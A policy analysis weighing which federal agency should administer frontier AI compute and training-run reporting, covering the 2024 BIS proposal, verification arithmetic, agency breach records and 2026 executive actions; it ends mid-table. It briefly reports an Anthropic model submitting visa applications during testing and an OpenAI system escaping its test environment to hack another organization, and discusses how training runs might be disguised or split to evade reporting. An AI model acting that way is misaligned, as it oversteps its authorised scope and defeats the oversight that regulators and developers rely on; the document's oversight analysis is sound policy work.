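# Which Federal Agency Should Administer Frontier AI Compute and Training-Run Reporting

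## What would AI companies report, and why does the choice of agency matter?

Under proposed compute and training-run reporting requirements in the United States, AI developers that train the largest models, and data-center operators that own machines capable of training them, would have to tell the federal government what they are building and how they protect it. The government has tried this once, through an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. As of early December 2026, no federal statute appears to require such reports. If Congress passes one, it will have to decide which agency writes and enforces the detailed rules and receives the reports.

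### The basic terms

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. The developer passes data through the model and repeatedly adjusts its weights, a very large set of numbers, until the model performs well. For the largest models this can take months. Engineers measure the size of a run by its total number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A run of 10^26 FLOP uses a one followed by 26 zeros of them. Reporting rules use this total for training runs, but they measure hardware by its speed, in operations per second.

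The hardware is a computing cluster, a large group of AI chips linked by fast networks so they can work on one training run. Dividing the total operations in a run by the cluster's speed gives the time the run needs. The Future of Life Institute calculated in its *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024) that a cluster performing 10^20 operations per second would finish a run of 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 11 days. This assumes the chips run at their theoretical maximum speed. In practice they run slower, so a real run would take longer.

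A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time, but policymakers have not agreed on how to identify one. The 2023 order used the number of operations in training. The Great American AI Act, a 2026 House draft, uses the developer's size and covers those with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the law firm Haug Partners. Under a June 2026 executive order, officials use classified benchmark tests, and the National Security Agency makes the final decision on which models qualify, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). The definition affects which agency could do the work, because a handful of engineers can check a count of operations against a company's records, while a classified test requires people with security clearances.

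Reporting is also a much lighter demand than testing or licensing. A company that has to report submits facts about its own work and continues working. In testing, someone outside the company runs the model to look for dangerous abilities. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department's standards laboratory, does this before release under voluntary agreements with major developers (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Under a licensing system, a company could not release its model until the government agreed. The June 2026 order rules out mandatory licensing and offers developers a voluntary 30-day window before release, according to Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order*. The 2023 order blurred the line between reporting and testing a little by requiring companies to report the results of their own safety tests, but it did not make release depend on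 those results.

### The 2023 order

President Biden created the reporting duty in section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which directed the Secretary of Commerce to impose it within 90 days. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defense.

Two groups had to report. The first was companies developing "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. These companies had to describe their training activities, say who owned and held the model weights, explain how they protected the training and the weights,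 and share the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. The second group was anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster, and they had to report its location and computing power.

The order set temporary thresholds and required Commerce to replace them with its own and keep those up to date. Commerce gave the work to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), best known for running export controls. BIS already held the necessary powers under the Defense Production Act and used them to survey industries that matter to the military. On January 26, 2024, it sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. That September it proposed to replace the one-time survey with an ongoing reporting requirement, with some of the thresholds changed.

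| Trigger for reporting | Order of October 2023 | BIS proposal of September 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training run | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Run using mainly biological sequence data | Over 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster speed | 10^20 operations per second | Over 10^20 operations per second |
| Cluster network | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
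| Cluster location | All machines in one data center | No such condition |

### The rule BIS proposed

BIS published its proposal in the Federal Register on September 11, 2024. The reporting duty would have covered US citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the country, and any organization formed under US law, including its foreign branches. Universities and other nonprofits would also have been covered. The only trigger for filing would have been a training run or cluster above the technical threshold, either under way or planned within six months.

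On the 15th of January, April, July and October, the company would have emailed BIS a short notice of its activities and its plans for the next six months. BIS would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to fix incomplete answers and seven days to respond if BIS asked for clarification. A company with nothing new to report would confirm that each quarter, and could stop after seven such confirmations in a row.

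Like the order, the questions had to cover training activities, control of the weights, security measures and red-team results. But BIS could add other topics, and the list already included "other information" about safety, reliability or national security risks. In effect, BIS would have decided how much companies disclosed, and it could have changed that from one quarter to the next.

The schedule relied heavily on companies' own forecasts. If a developer filed on April 15, decided the next day to start a large training run, and finished it in June, BIS would first hear of it on July 15. A developer with a cluster well above the threshold could well finish a run that quickly.

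BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, all of them well-resourced technology firms, and it expected the number to grow. It put the reporting burden for all filers combined at 5,000 hours a year.

### What commenters objected to

Industry groups mostly accepted reporting but complained about the workload. Dividing 5,000 hours among 15 companies gives about 333 hours each. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called this too low, since a single report would need input from engineers, testers, lawyers and the people who forecast customers' demand for computing. The Chamber described 333 hours as the maximum BIS had in mind, but it is the minimum, because dividing the same total among fewer companies gives each one more hours. The Chamber wanted annual reports. Two technology trade associations would have accepted reports every six months: CCIA, in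 *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024), and SIIA, in *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024). The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported quarterly filing and argued that the cost was minimal compared with the cost of building such models. None of these groups published hours from an actual filing, so it is hard to say who was right about the burden.

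The complaints about unclear wording were stronger. CCIA and the Chamber both asked whether a company had to keep reporting a cluster it had already reported. CCIA also found the definition of "training run" unclear, with some reason. BIS defined it as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, including both initial training and later fine-tuning, but did not settle whether the two stages count as one run. If a developer spends 8 × 10^25 operations on initial training and 4 × 10^25 on fine-tuning, the model passes the threshold only if the stages are counted together.

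Companies were to send their notices to an ordinary email address, even though BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and the Defense Production Act generally forbids officials to disclose it. SIIA warned that encrypting an attachment and emailing the password separately gives little protection once an intruder has access to the inbox. It suggested a secure portal like one that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs for software companies. The Center for AI Policy asked for encrypted file sharing, and several trade groups wanted a clear exemption from public-records requests.

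The Center for Data Innovation, in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024), argued that BIS should set its thresholds by performance, because a model trained with less computing power can be more dangerous than one trained with more. It added that open-source projects often have no clear owner who could report who holds the weights. The point about danger is correct, but a performance threshold has a drawback for reporting, because nobody can measure a model's performance until at least part of the training is done. A developer does know roughly how many operations a run will take before it starts.

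The Future of Life Institute wanted BIS to go further than it had proposed. It asked for notice within a week when a model showed unforeseen dangerous abilities, raw test data instead of averages, a confidential channel for employees to report risks, and a national registry of large groups of AI chips. The registry would have given BIS a way to find companies that failed to file, whereas BIS's proposal relied on companies to come forward.

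The most serious objection, from Republicans in Congress, concerned the legal basis. At a House hearing in March 2024, Representative Nancy Mace called this use of the Defense Production Act "executive overreach and quite frankly illegal", as The Washington Times (2024) reported. Representative Jay Obernolte told the Secretary of Commerce that June that the Act was meant for securing munitions supplies in wartime, according to Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024). BIS argued that military suppliers were coming to depend on AI models, so the government needed to know whether those models would be available, reliable and secure. The Act expressly allows the government to collect information for studies of the defense industrial base. A one-time survey fits that description well, but a permanent quarterly duty that extends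 to whether a model can copy itself is harder to justify. A statute written for the purpose would avoid the problem. Obernolte later co-authored the Great American AI Act, so he evidently does not object to every federal duty on AI developers.

### Where the rule stands now

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule. The policy database AGORA's entry for the rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), lists it as proposed and not finalized. Congress had extended the order's legal basis, the Defense Production Act, only through September 2026, according to Lawfare, so a future president's ability to restore the order would depend on a further extension. Meanwhile, California and New York have begun to impose their own transparency and incident-reporting duties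 on frontier developers, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

### The same duty under two agencies

Suppose Congress enacted the 2024 proposal almost word for word, including the power to update the thresholds, and only had to choose the agency. A developer plans a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations and files its notice.

If the notice goes to BIS, an office that studies the defense industry will receive it. Its staff would probably concentrate on who controls the weights, how well the company guards them, and whether military suppliers can rely on the model. They would have the company's account of its red-team tests, but the 2024 proposal did not provide for anyone to repeat those tests.

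If CAISI runs the reporting program, the same answers will reach people who test frontier models themselves, and who could compare the company's results with their own and notice omissions. CAISI might well also extend the reporting duty to smaller models that perform unusually well, because its predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, published draft guidelines in July 2024 that judge a model's risk by its capabilities, as the Center for Data Innovation pointed out. However, developers now work with CAISI by choice, and they may become more guarded with testers who can also penalize them.

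The same reporting mandate could produce quite different systems, depending on how the agency in charge uses its considerable discretion. In its 2024 proposal, BIS decided on its own initiative to triple the network speed in the definition of a cluster, drop the single-building condition and have companies report by email.

Five candidates come up most often:

- BIS wrote the 2024 proposal and still regulates advanced chips, most recently in a November 2026 rule on remote access to them, which it announced in its *News and Updates*.
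- CAISI has the government's closest working relationship with frontier developers, but that relationship rests on voluntary agreements.
- The Department of Energy runs the national laboratories, and under the 2023 order it had to build tools for testing whether AI models could help create nuclear, biological or chemical threats.
- The Department of Homeland Security could act through CISA, which is responsible for a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks and whose rule under that law was still only a proposal when the technology trade group ITI commented on it in 2025.
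- A new independent agency would have no other industry to look after and no department head above it, but Congress would have to create, fund and staff it from nothing.

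## What must the agency be able to do?

Suppose a company files a notice on April 15 for a training run that starts on May 1. It plans to use 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so the company expects 40 percent of the theoretical maximum. Multiplying the three figures gives 4 × 10^19 operations per second. At that rate, the run passes 10^26 operations, the threshold in the 2024 proposal, after about 29 days. It reaches its planned total of 5 × 10^26 after about 145 days, in late September.

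### Checking the arithmetic

The agency must be able to judge whether the inputs are believable, especially the 40 percent, which is harder than multiplying them. Had the company claimed 8 percent for the same chips over the same 145 days, the calculated total would have been exactly 10^26 operations, which does not exceed the threshold. From the chip count and the dates alone, the agency could work out only a ceiling of about 1.25 × 10^27. It needs someone who knows that 8 percent is implausibly low for a well-funded developer and who will ask for the logs.

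The agency could also check a company's report against its electricity use. Analysts often estimate a run's energy use by multiplying a chip's maximum rated power by the reported chip-hours, according to *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025). An H100 is rated at up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them would draw about 70 megawatts before cooling and use about 243 gigawatt-hours in 145 days. A company that claimed to have stopped after 26 days, just short of the threshold, should have used about 44 gigawatt-hours. The utility's records would show the difference but would not prove a violation, because the company could have spent the other four months answering customers' queries on the same machines.

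A better meter might settle that. During training, chips alternate about once a second between heavy calculation and a quieter phase of exchanging results, and the building's power draw rises and falls accordingly. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, developed a method that tracks this rhythm even as it drifts. With a meter that takes at least two readings a second, it caught at least 96 percent of undisguised runs, at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The best disguise they found, drastically varying the work in each cycle, hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the method still caught at least 87 percent of those runs, and in small-scale training the disguise required 93 to 267 percent more computing for the same result. However, all the power data was simulated, and other work with a similar rhythm would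 also set off the alarm. The agency would also need a legal right to install the meter.

An agency could also ask the operator to account for everything its chips did. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes adding up the declared uses, re-running some of them as a check, and comparing the total with what the chips could have done. This is difficult partly because chips often repeat operations during training to save memory, so a run declared as 10^25 operations may have involved 1.5 × 10^25. By the same ratio, a developer could declare 7 × 10^25 operations while its chips performed 1.05 × 10^26, and whether it had to report would depend on which count the rule used.

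The method also works less well for the largest companies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a small fraction of all computing can fall within the margin of error. A company with a million of these chips could perform about 1.3 × 10^28 operations a year at 40 percent utilization, and a run of 10^26 would use less than 1 percent of that.

### Spotting a run split in two

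Splitting the hypothetical run in half would not exempt the company from reporting, because each half would still be well over the threshold. But a developer planning a run of 1.8 × 10^26 operations could perform 9 × 10^25 in one data center, save the weights, and have a subsidiary continue the training in another. If the rule treated these as separate runs, each would fall below the threshold and neither company would have to file.

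To catch this, the agency would have to find out who owns the subsidiary and where its starting weights came from. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes secure processors that would attach a "receipt" to each intermediate result, listing the operations that produced it. An inspector could use the receipts to add up the operations from the model's random starting point onward, however many companies had taken part. Until chips carry such processors, the agency will depend on company records, cloud contracts and interviews with staff.

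### Trade secrets and classified information

A competitor who saw the filing would learn how much computing the company's next model needs, and a spy would learn where the weights are and how the company guards them. Two laws protect the commercial information. One of them, the Trade Secrets Act, makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information without legal authority, with penalties of up to a year in prison and loss of the job. The act refers to federal officers and employees, so it may not cover the contractors who run most of the Energy Department's laboratories. Congress could use the reporting statute to extend the prohibition to them.

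The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, but its fourth exemption lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private too. An agency should therefore put that promise in writing. The exemption would not cover facts that a developer already publishes, for instance under California's transparency law, and it does not authorize officials to withhold anything from Congress.

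Most of the filing would arrive unclassified. Officials might classify parts of it after combining it with intelligence or adding their own test results. The three classification levels depend on the harm that disclosure could do to national security: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. To read a classified document, an employee must hold a clearance at that level, granted after a background investigation, and need the contents for their work. Compartmented information, which usually concerns intelligence sources and methods, requires separate approval for each compartment. Staff read and discuss it only in accredited rooms built to resist eavesdropping, and they leave their phones outside.

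The Energy Department has its own clearances. The Atomic Energy Act classifies information about the design of nuclear weapons as Restricted Data from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. The department's Q clearance is comparable to Top Secret and can give access to all levels of Restricted Data. Its L clearance is closer to Secret and gives access only to the Confidential level. A Commerce official with an ordinary Top Secret clearance might need an Energy colleague to judge whether a model had revealed part of a weapon design.

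Before a company's staff can get clearances, a government agency or a cleared contractor must sponsor the company, and investigators must examine its foreign ownership and clear its senior managers. With narrow exceptions, only US citizens can get individual clearances, but AI developers employ many foreign nationals. The agency could therefore find a dangerous flaw through a classified test and be unable to explain it to the engineer best placed to fix it.

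Classified testing also needs chips on classified networks, and these are scarce. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a March 2026 America First Policy Institute brief by Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood, reports that US Central Command acquired 28 H100s for such a network in 2025. The command's chief data officer knew of nobody else in the Defense Department with as much. At 40 percent utilization, 28 chips would take about 280 years to perform 10^26 operations. An agency could not repeat a developer's work on a cluster that size, though testing a finished model takes far less computing than training one.

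### How well the candidates have kept data safe

Intruders have broken into systems at all three candidate departments. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, Russia's foreign intelligence service used a compromised network-management program to enter several agencies, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Cybersecurity* (2022). Utility Dive reported that Commerce and Homeland Security were among the first known victims and that Energy then acknowledged an attack on its own systems. An Energy spokeswoman said in *DOE Update on Cyber Incident Related to Solar Winds Compromise* (2020) that the investigation had so far found the malware only on business networks. She confirmed in The Hill's *Energy Dept., nuclear agency breached as part of massive cyberattack* that these included networks at the National Nuclear Security Administration, the department's nuclear weapons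 agency.

The Department of Homeland Security admitted that the SolarWinds attackers had targeted a "small number" of accounts. *SolarWinds cyberhack gained access to then-acting DHS chief's emails* (Levine and Barr, 2021) cites sources who said the victims included the acting secretary and dozens of other officials. *CISA Made Progress*, an audit by the department's inspector general, found that CISA, which coordinates the defense of federal networks, did not have the backup communications, staff or secure space to respond effectively.

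In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to forge login tokens and get into Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's email. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) blamed "a cascade of security failures at Microsoft" and called the intrusion preventable. The State Department noticed it first, using an alert its own staff had written and a log that came only with a more expensive Microsoft license. The breach, which Commerce did not cause, shows the risk in BIS's 2024 plan to take quarterly notices by email.

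Commerce's own defenses have also done badly in tests. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Fundamental Deficiencies in OS' Cybersecurity Incident Response Program* (2023) found that the Secretary's office had not set up its security tools properly to detect simulated attacks. Two years later, the Inspector General's evaluators tested BIS. Their report, *BIS Needs to Improve Its Incident Response Capabilities*, found that BIS "could not detect our attacks until we intentionally acted to trigger alerts" (quoted in MeriTalk) and then failed to contain the potential damage. This is the most worrying item in Commerce's record because BIS would have held the filings.

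The closest precedent for a stolen AI filing is a 2024 intrusion at CISA. Its Chemical Security Assessment Tool held mandatory reports from chemical plants, including lists of dangerous chemicals and plans for guarding them. Between January 23 and 26, an intruder broke into a device connected to the tool and installed software for running commands. CISA (2024) told the companies in June that it had found no evidence of stolen data. CISA had encrypted all the information and kept the keys out of the intruder's reach. The filings at risk went back to 2007, so a rule requiring CISA to delete old reports would have reduced the exposure.

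Hackers breached the nuclear security agency again in July 2025 through a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint document software. Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack* (2025) cites a person with knowledge of the matter who said that no sensitive or classified information was known to have been lost. The Energy Department said the attack had affected "a very small number of systems" and attributed this partly to its wide use of Microsoft's cloud, according to *Microsoft SharePoint vulnerability impacts U.S. nuclear agency systems* (2025). Microsoft's cloud had been the weak point in the 2023 breach, so moving filings to or from the cloud would not by itself secure them.

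Homeland Security has had the worst security record in 2026. In July it confirmed a breach of an unclassified system, which GovExec identified as the network it uses to share sensitive information with local and foreign police (cited in Satter 2026, *US Department of Homeland Security says it is probing a cyber breach*). Officials had twice dismissed the intrusion as a false alarm (DiMolfetta 2026, *DHS network intrusion was twice ruled a false positive before breach confirmed*). In October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Watchdog to examine summertime hack of DHS information network, other incidents* that GAO is expected to criticize the department for telling Congress late. Later that month, a group opposed to immigration enforcement claimed to have records on more than 41,000 employees and contractors (DiMolfetta 2026, *DHS personnel leak exposes contact details and sensitive job information*).

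On this record the Energy Department looks safest, though the evidence is mostly its own statements and one unnamed source. Its advantage may also be smaller than it looks. The department said in 2020 that intruders had reached only business networks, but an AI company's unclassified filing would normally be stored on that kind of network. A new agency would have no record of breaches, but it would probably buy much of the same software.

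### Sharing, questions and penalties

The agency would need to show parts of the filing to weapons experts or intelligence analysts elsewhere in government. GAO found that sharing information between agencies was often slow and difficult, even during the emergency response to SolarWinds. Naming the permitted recipients in the statute would at least remove doubts about whether the Trade Secrets Act allows the sharing.

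The agency has to send its questions quickly. If the company has 30 days to answer, as in the 2024 proposal, and the agency takes two weeks to write its questions, the answers will arrive on May 29, a day before the run passes the threshold. Writing good questions takes people who have trained large models, and such people are expensive to hire. Salvador and colleagues put the top salary on the main federal pay scale at $195,200, while the median software engineer in the industry earns more than $500,000. Experts who join the government may also have to sell most of their shares in technology companies.

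Now suppose the company states that its weights never left one secure building, and an employee reveals that the company copied them to a server abroad. A knowingly false statement to a federal agency can bring up to five years in prison, but only the Justice Department can prosecute. The agency has to preserve the logs, question witnesses and show that the company knew its statement was false. For lesser violations, the agency needs the power to impose large fines itself. Under the Defense Production Act, willfully ignoring a demand for information carries a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. By comparison, the training run would cost nearly $700 million at an assumed two dollars per chip-hour.

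The company's chief executive might also call the White House and ask it to stop the investigation. Whether the agency could continue would depend largely on who can dismiss its head and who controls its budget.

### The four tests

| Test | What the agency must do | Evidence that counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical capacity | Judge whether a filing is plausible and ask useful questions | Staff who have trained or tested large models; access to chips; errors they have caught in other companies' data |
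| Clearance infrastructure | Protect commercial and classified secrets, and discuss them with people entitled to know | Cleared staff, accredited rooms and classified networks already in use; results of security tests; past breaches |
| Enforcement culture | Act on late, incomplete or false filings | Inspections, fines and referrals to prosecutors, especially against large companies; how long cases take |
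| Political exposure | Keep applying the law when powerful people object | Who can dismiss the head and cut the budget; whether a statute created the office; past reversals |

Doing well on one test may make an agency do worse on another. Requiring clearances for every technical post would exclude foreign researchers and delay hiring everyone else. Fines could make developers more guarded with the agency's engineers, and CAISI's testers would face the same risk. A new agency outside the departments might be better protected from a president, but it would start without cleared staff or accredited rooms.

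Secrecy also makes political interference harder to detect. If the filings and the agency's questions are confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether officials dropped a case because the evidence was weak or because someone told them to. Regular confidential reports to congressional committees would help, provided the committees had staff with security clearances who understood the reports.

If an agency lacks chips and secure rooms, Congress could pay for them within a few years, and it could raise salaries for technical staff. Congress would have a harder time getting an agency that has always relied on cooperation to penalize the companies it works with.

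## Who examines frontier AI for the government today?

As of early December 2026, developers decide whether to let the federal government examine their models, at least formally. President Trump built most of the current system through an executive order in June, an accord with six companies in September and a task force in October. A reporting statute would have to replace or absorb this system.

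### The June order

On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Most of it concerns cybersecurity. It requires agencies to protect their own networks and the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and officials coordinate the search for software flaws. Even Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, wrote that few people would object to such measures in isolation.

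Section 3 of the order, on frontier models, puts the Treasury, CISA, and the National Security Agency (NSA) in charge. The NSA is the part of the Defense Department that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive systems. The three bodies had until August 1 to produce classified benchmarks of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", but must first consult CISA and White House officials. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through NIST, and the order does not mention CAISI, as Axios noted in *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape*.

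Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building would be covered. It can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before "trusted partners", such as infrastructure companies, receive it early, and it can help choose those partners. The public may get the model later than the partners do, though news reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer that offered three days would still fit the order's description.

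The law firm A&O Shearman, in *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*, pointed out that the order has no criteria for choosing trusted partners. Representative Don Beyer complained that the order gives no clear guidance on how to respond to threats that testers find, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. The order also relies on existing budgets, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse.

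For a reporting program, the order's main limitation is that it concerns models and their hacking skills. It would not cover computing clusters or a model that was excellent at biology but poor at hacking. Its 30-day window also opens late. The company from the previous section files a notice on April 15 and trains from May 1 to late September. If it plans to give the model to trusted partners on November 1, the window opens on October 2, more than five months after the notice would have arrived. The company could approach the government sooner, but it would not have to.

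### A framework the public cannot read

SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) says that by August 3, White House officials had reportedly finished the framework's outline and invited Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta to review a draft. The companies were to meet with the Office of the National Cyber Director, the president's cybersecurity office. The White House did not publish the document. Only participating companies would learn the details, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry. Aya Ibrahim, a fellow at the institute, objected that the public cannot judge the quality or relevance of benchmarks it cannot see.

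The government has good reason to keep the tests secret. Developers could train their models to pass a published hacking test, and foreign governments could learn which attacks worry US officials most. But this hardly justifies withholding the rules, because the White House could say how a company submits a model and what officials do with the results without revealing any test questions.

CNN's Hadas Gold reported in *‘It feels like early COVID’*, citing people familiar with the matter, that developers were also unsure which types of model the government would review. This uncertainty is a nuisance in a voluntary program, where a company can ask, but it would be a serious defect in a reporting statute, because a company cannot fairly be fined for failing to report when it crosses a threshold it was not allowed to know. Congress would need a public trigger for reporting, such as a number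 of computing operations, even if classified tests later determined how the government responded.

The administration has not relied only on voluntary cooperation. In 2026 it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, and it asked OpenAI to limit a release to partners the government had approved. Both companies objected, and both eventually released their models widely. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) calls the June order voluntary in form but stresses how much institutional machinery it creates. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) goes further, saying that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalize the current approach. That description fits the two disputes well but not the order, which expressly declines to authorize mandatory licensing.

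### The accord and the task force

On September 29, Trump and executives from six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's new name for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now includes his AI company xAI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it asks developers to set up four layers of oversight:

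- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The accord creates no legal requirements, though it says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. The auditors' reports go to the company's board, and Mascellino's account mentions no duty to send them to the government.

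Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on social media on October 4. He said it would coordinate the federal effort to keep the country ahead in AI, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defense; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, whom Trump had earlier chosen to run the government's personnel office. The vice president and the defense and Treasury secretaries are also members, according to Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026).

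Trump did not say what powers the group would have, as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted, and no statute appears to give it any. Its members, however, keep the powers of their own offices. Ferguson's commission, for instance, was already investigating Anthropic and OpenAI under consumer-protection law. A company that ignores the task force therefore breaks no rule, but it risks antagonizing several officials who can use their existing powers against it.

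The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period, ending on February 12, 2027, for working out how the government should handle AI. The members commissioned a risk report from the president's science advisers and discussed no new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). They also assigned Michael to build a system for developers to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The group had already taken its first action, after a State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing, as Semafor's Ashley Gold (2026) reported in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. Its leaders warned developers that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but did not point to any law that sets a deadline.

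The accord's first deadlines came in December. The White House posted the commitments on X after a meeting on December 3, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them in full. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have its independent board committee meet to review compliance (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post).

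The December deadline is easy to meet because a company only has to hire an auditor by then, and the audit itself has no deadline. Each company picks its own auditor, and the published commitments do not specify how independent the auditor must be or which records it may see. A developer could keep its promise by signing a contract on December 30 for a narrow review of one control.

Clayton may later let the industry set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. He knows this kind of organization well because he used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises the one that polices American stockbrokers. But the stockbrokers' organization can fine and expel its members because a statute backs it up. An AI organization would need similar statutory backing to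 deal with a company that preferred to leave.

### Could an intelligence agency receive the reports?

Because Clayton is the chair and a defense official is building the incident system, an intelligence agency is a plausible sixth option for running a reporting program. The NSA is a more realistic candidate than Clayton's own office, because that office mostly coordinates the other intelligence agencies.

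The NSA has more cleared staff, secure rooms and classified networks than Commerce can match. Its analysts could compare a company's account of its security with intelligence about who is trying to steal the company's model weights. According to the Congressional Research Service, a presidential memorandum of June 5 directs the NSA, the Defense and Energy Departments and the Director of National Intelligence to help companies secure their data centers. Through this work, the NSA may well learn much of what a reporting statute would require companies to disclose about their clusters.

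The NSA also understands some findings better than a civilian regulator would. Hashim and colleagues reported in December that the NSA urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography standards after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed new results on breaking codes. Export-control officers would have needed outside help to interpret those results.

The NSA has impressive equipment but a weaker record of keeping secrets. Edward Snowden, a contractor, copied a vast number of its classified documents in 2013, and a group called the Shadow Brokers began publishing its hacking tools in 2016. Administration officials disagree about whether the NSA or CAISI should run the testing, and some told CNN that the NSA's strict rules for sensitive information would complicate it.

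The NSA also faces a more fundamental legal difficulty. Executive Order 12333, which has governed the intelligence agencies since 1981, restricts what they may collect about "United States persons", a term that covers most companies incorporated in the country. Consent is one accepted ground for collecting such information, so a voluntary framework suits the NSA, but mandatory reporting does not rest on consent. Congress would have to authorize the collection clearly and say whether analysts could search the filings for other purposes. It has been wary of such arrangements before. In 1947 it denied the new CIA any police, subpoena or law enforcement powers. That ban does not apply to the NSA, but letting the NSA demand records from American companies and fine them would depart markedly from the same tradition.

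The NSA would also have a conflict of interest, because its job includes breaking into foreign networks. If a developer reported a model unusually good at this, officials might prefer to use the ability quietly when they should be getting the flaws it exploits fixed. Foreign customers might also trust American models less if developers had to file their plans and security arrangements with a spy agency.

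The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, is also a large customer of these companies. In early 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to remove safeguards against the use of its models in autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. A federal court later ruled against the designation, though a related case was still pending when CNN reported on it. It would be hard to persuade Anthropic that the office reading its filings was neutral if Hegseth supervised that office.

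The NSA offers little protection from the White House either. Trump dismissed its director, General Timothy Haugh, in April 2025. The congressional intelligence committees could still examine the agency's decisions, but courts, journalists and rival companies would see even less of them than they would at a civilian agency. On balance, the NSA seems much better suited to testing selected models than to receiving everyone's reports.

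### What a voluntary system can supply

Voluntary arrangements have been quick to set up. Officials had a draft framework for the companies to read about two months after the June order, while BIS took more than ten months just to propose its rule under the 2023 order. The framework also promises participants confidentiality and limits on how officials use their models, which would help the government resist public-records requests.

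Companies have also disclosed incidents voluntarily, though nobody outside the companies knows how many they have not disclosed. In July, OpenAI disclosed that a system had escaped its test environment and hacked another organization, and Anthropic and Meta later reported incidents of their own. No federal statute appears to have required these disclosures, though the newer state laws on incident reporting may have encouraged them.

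The arrangements supply much less of the routine information that BIS wanted in 2024.

| What BIS would have collected | What the government gets by agreement |
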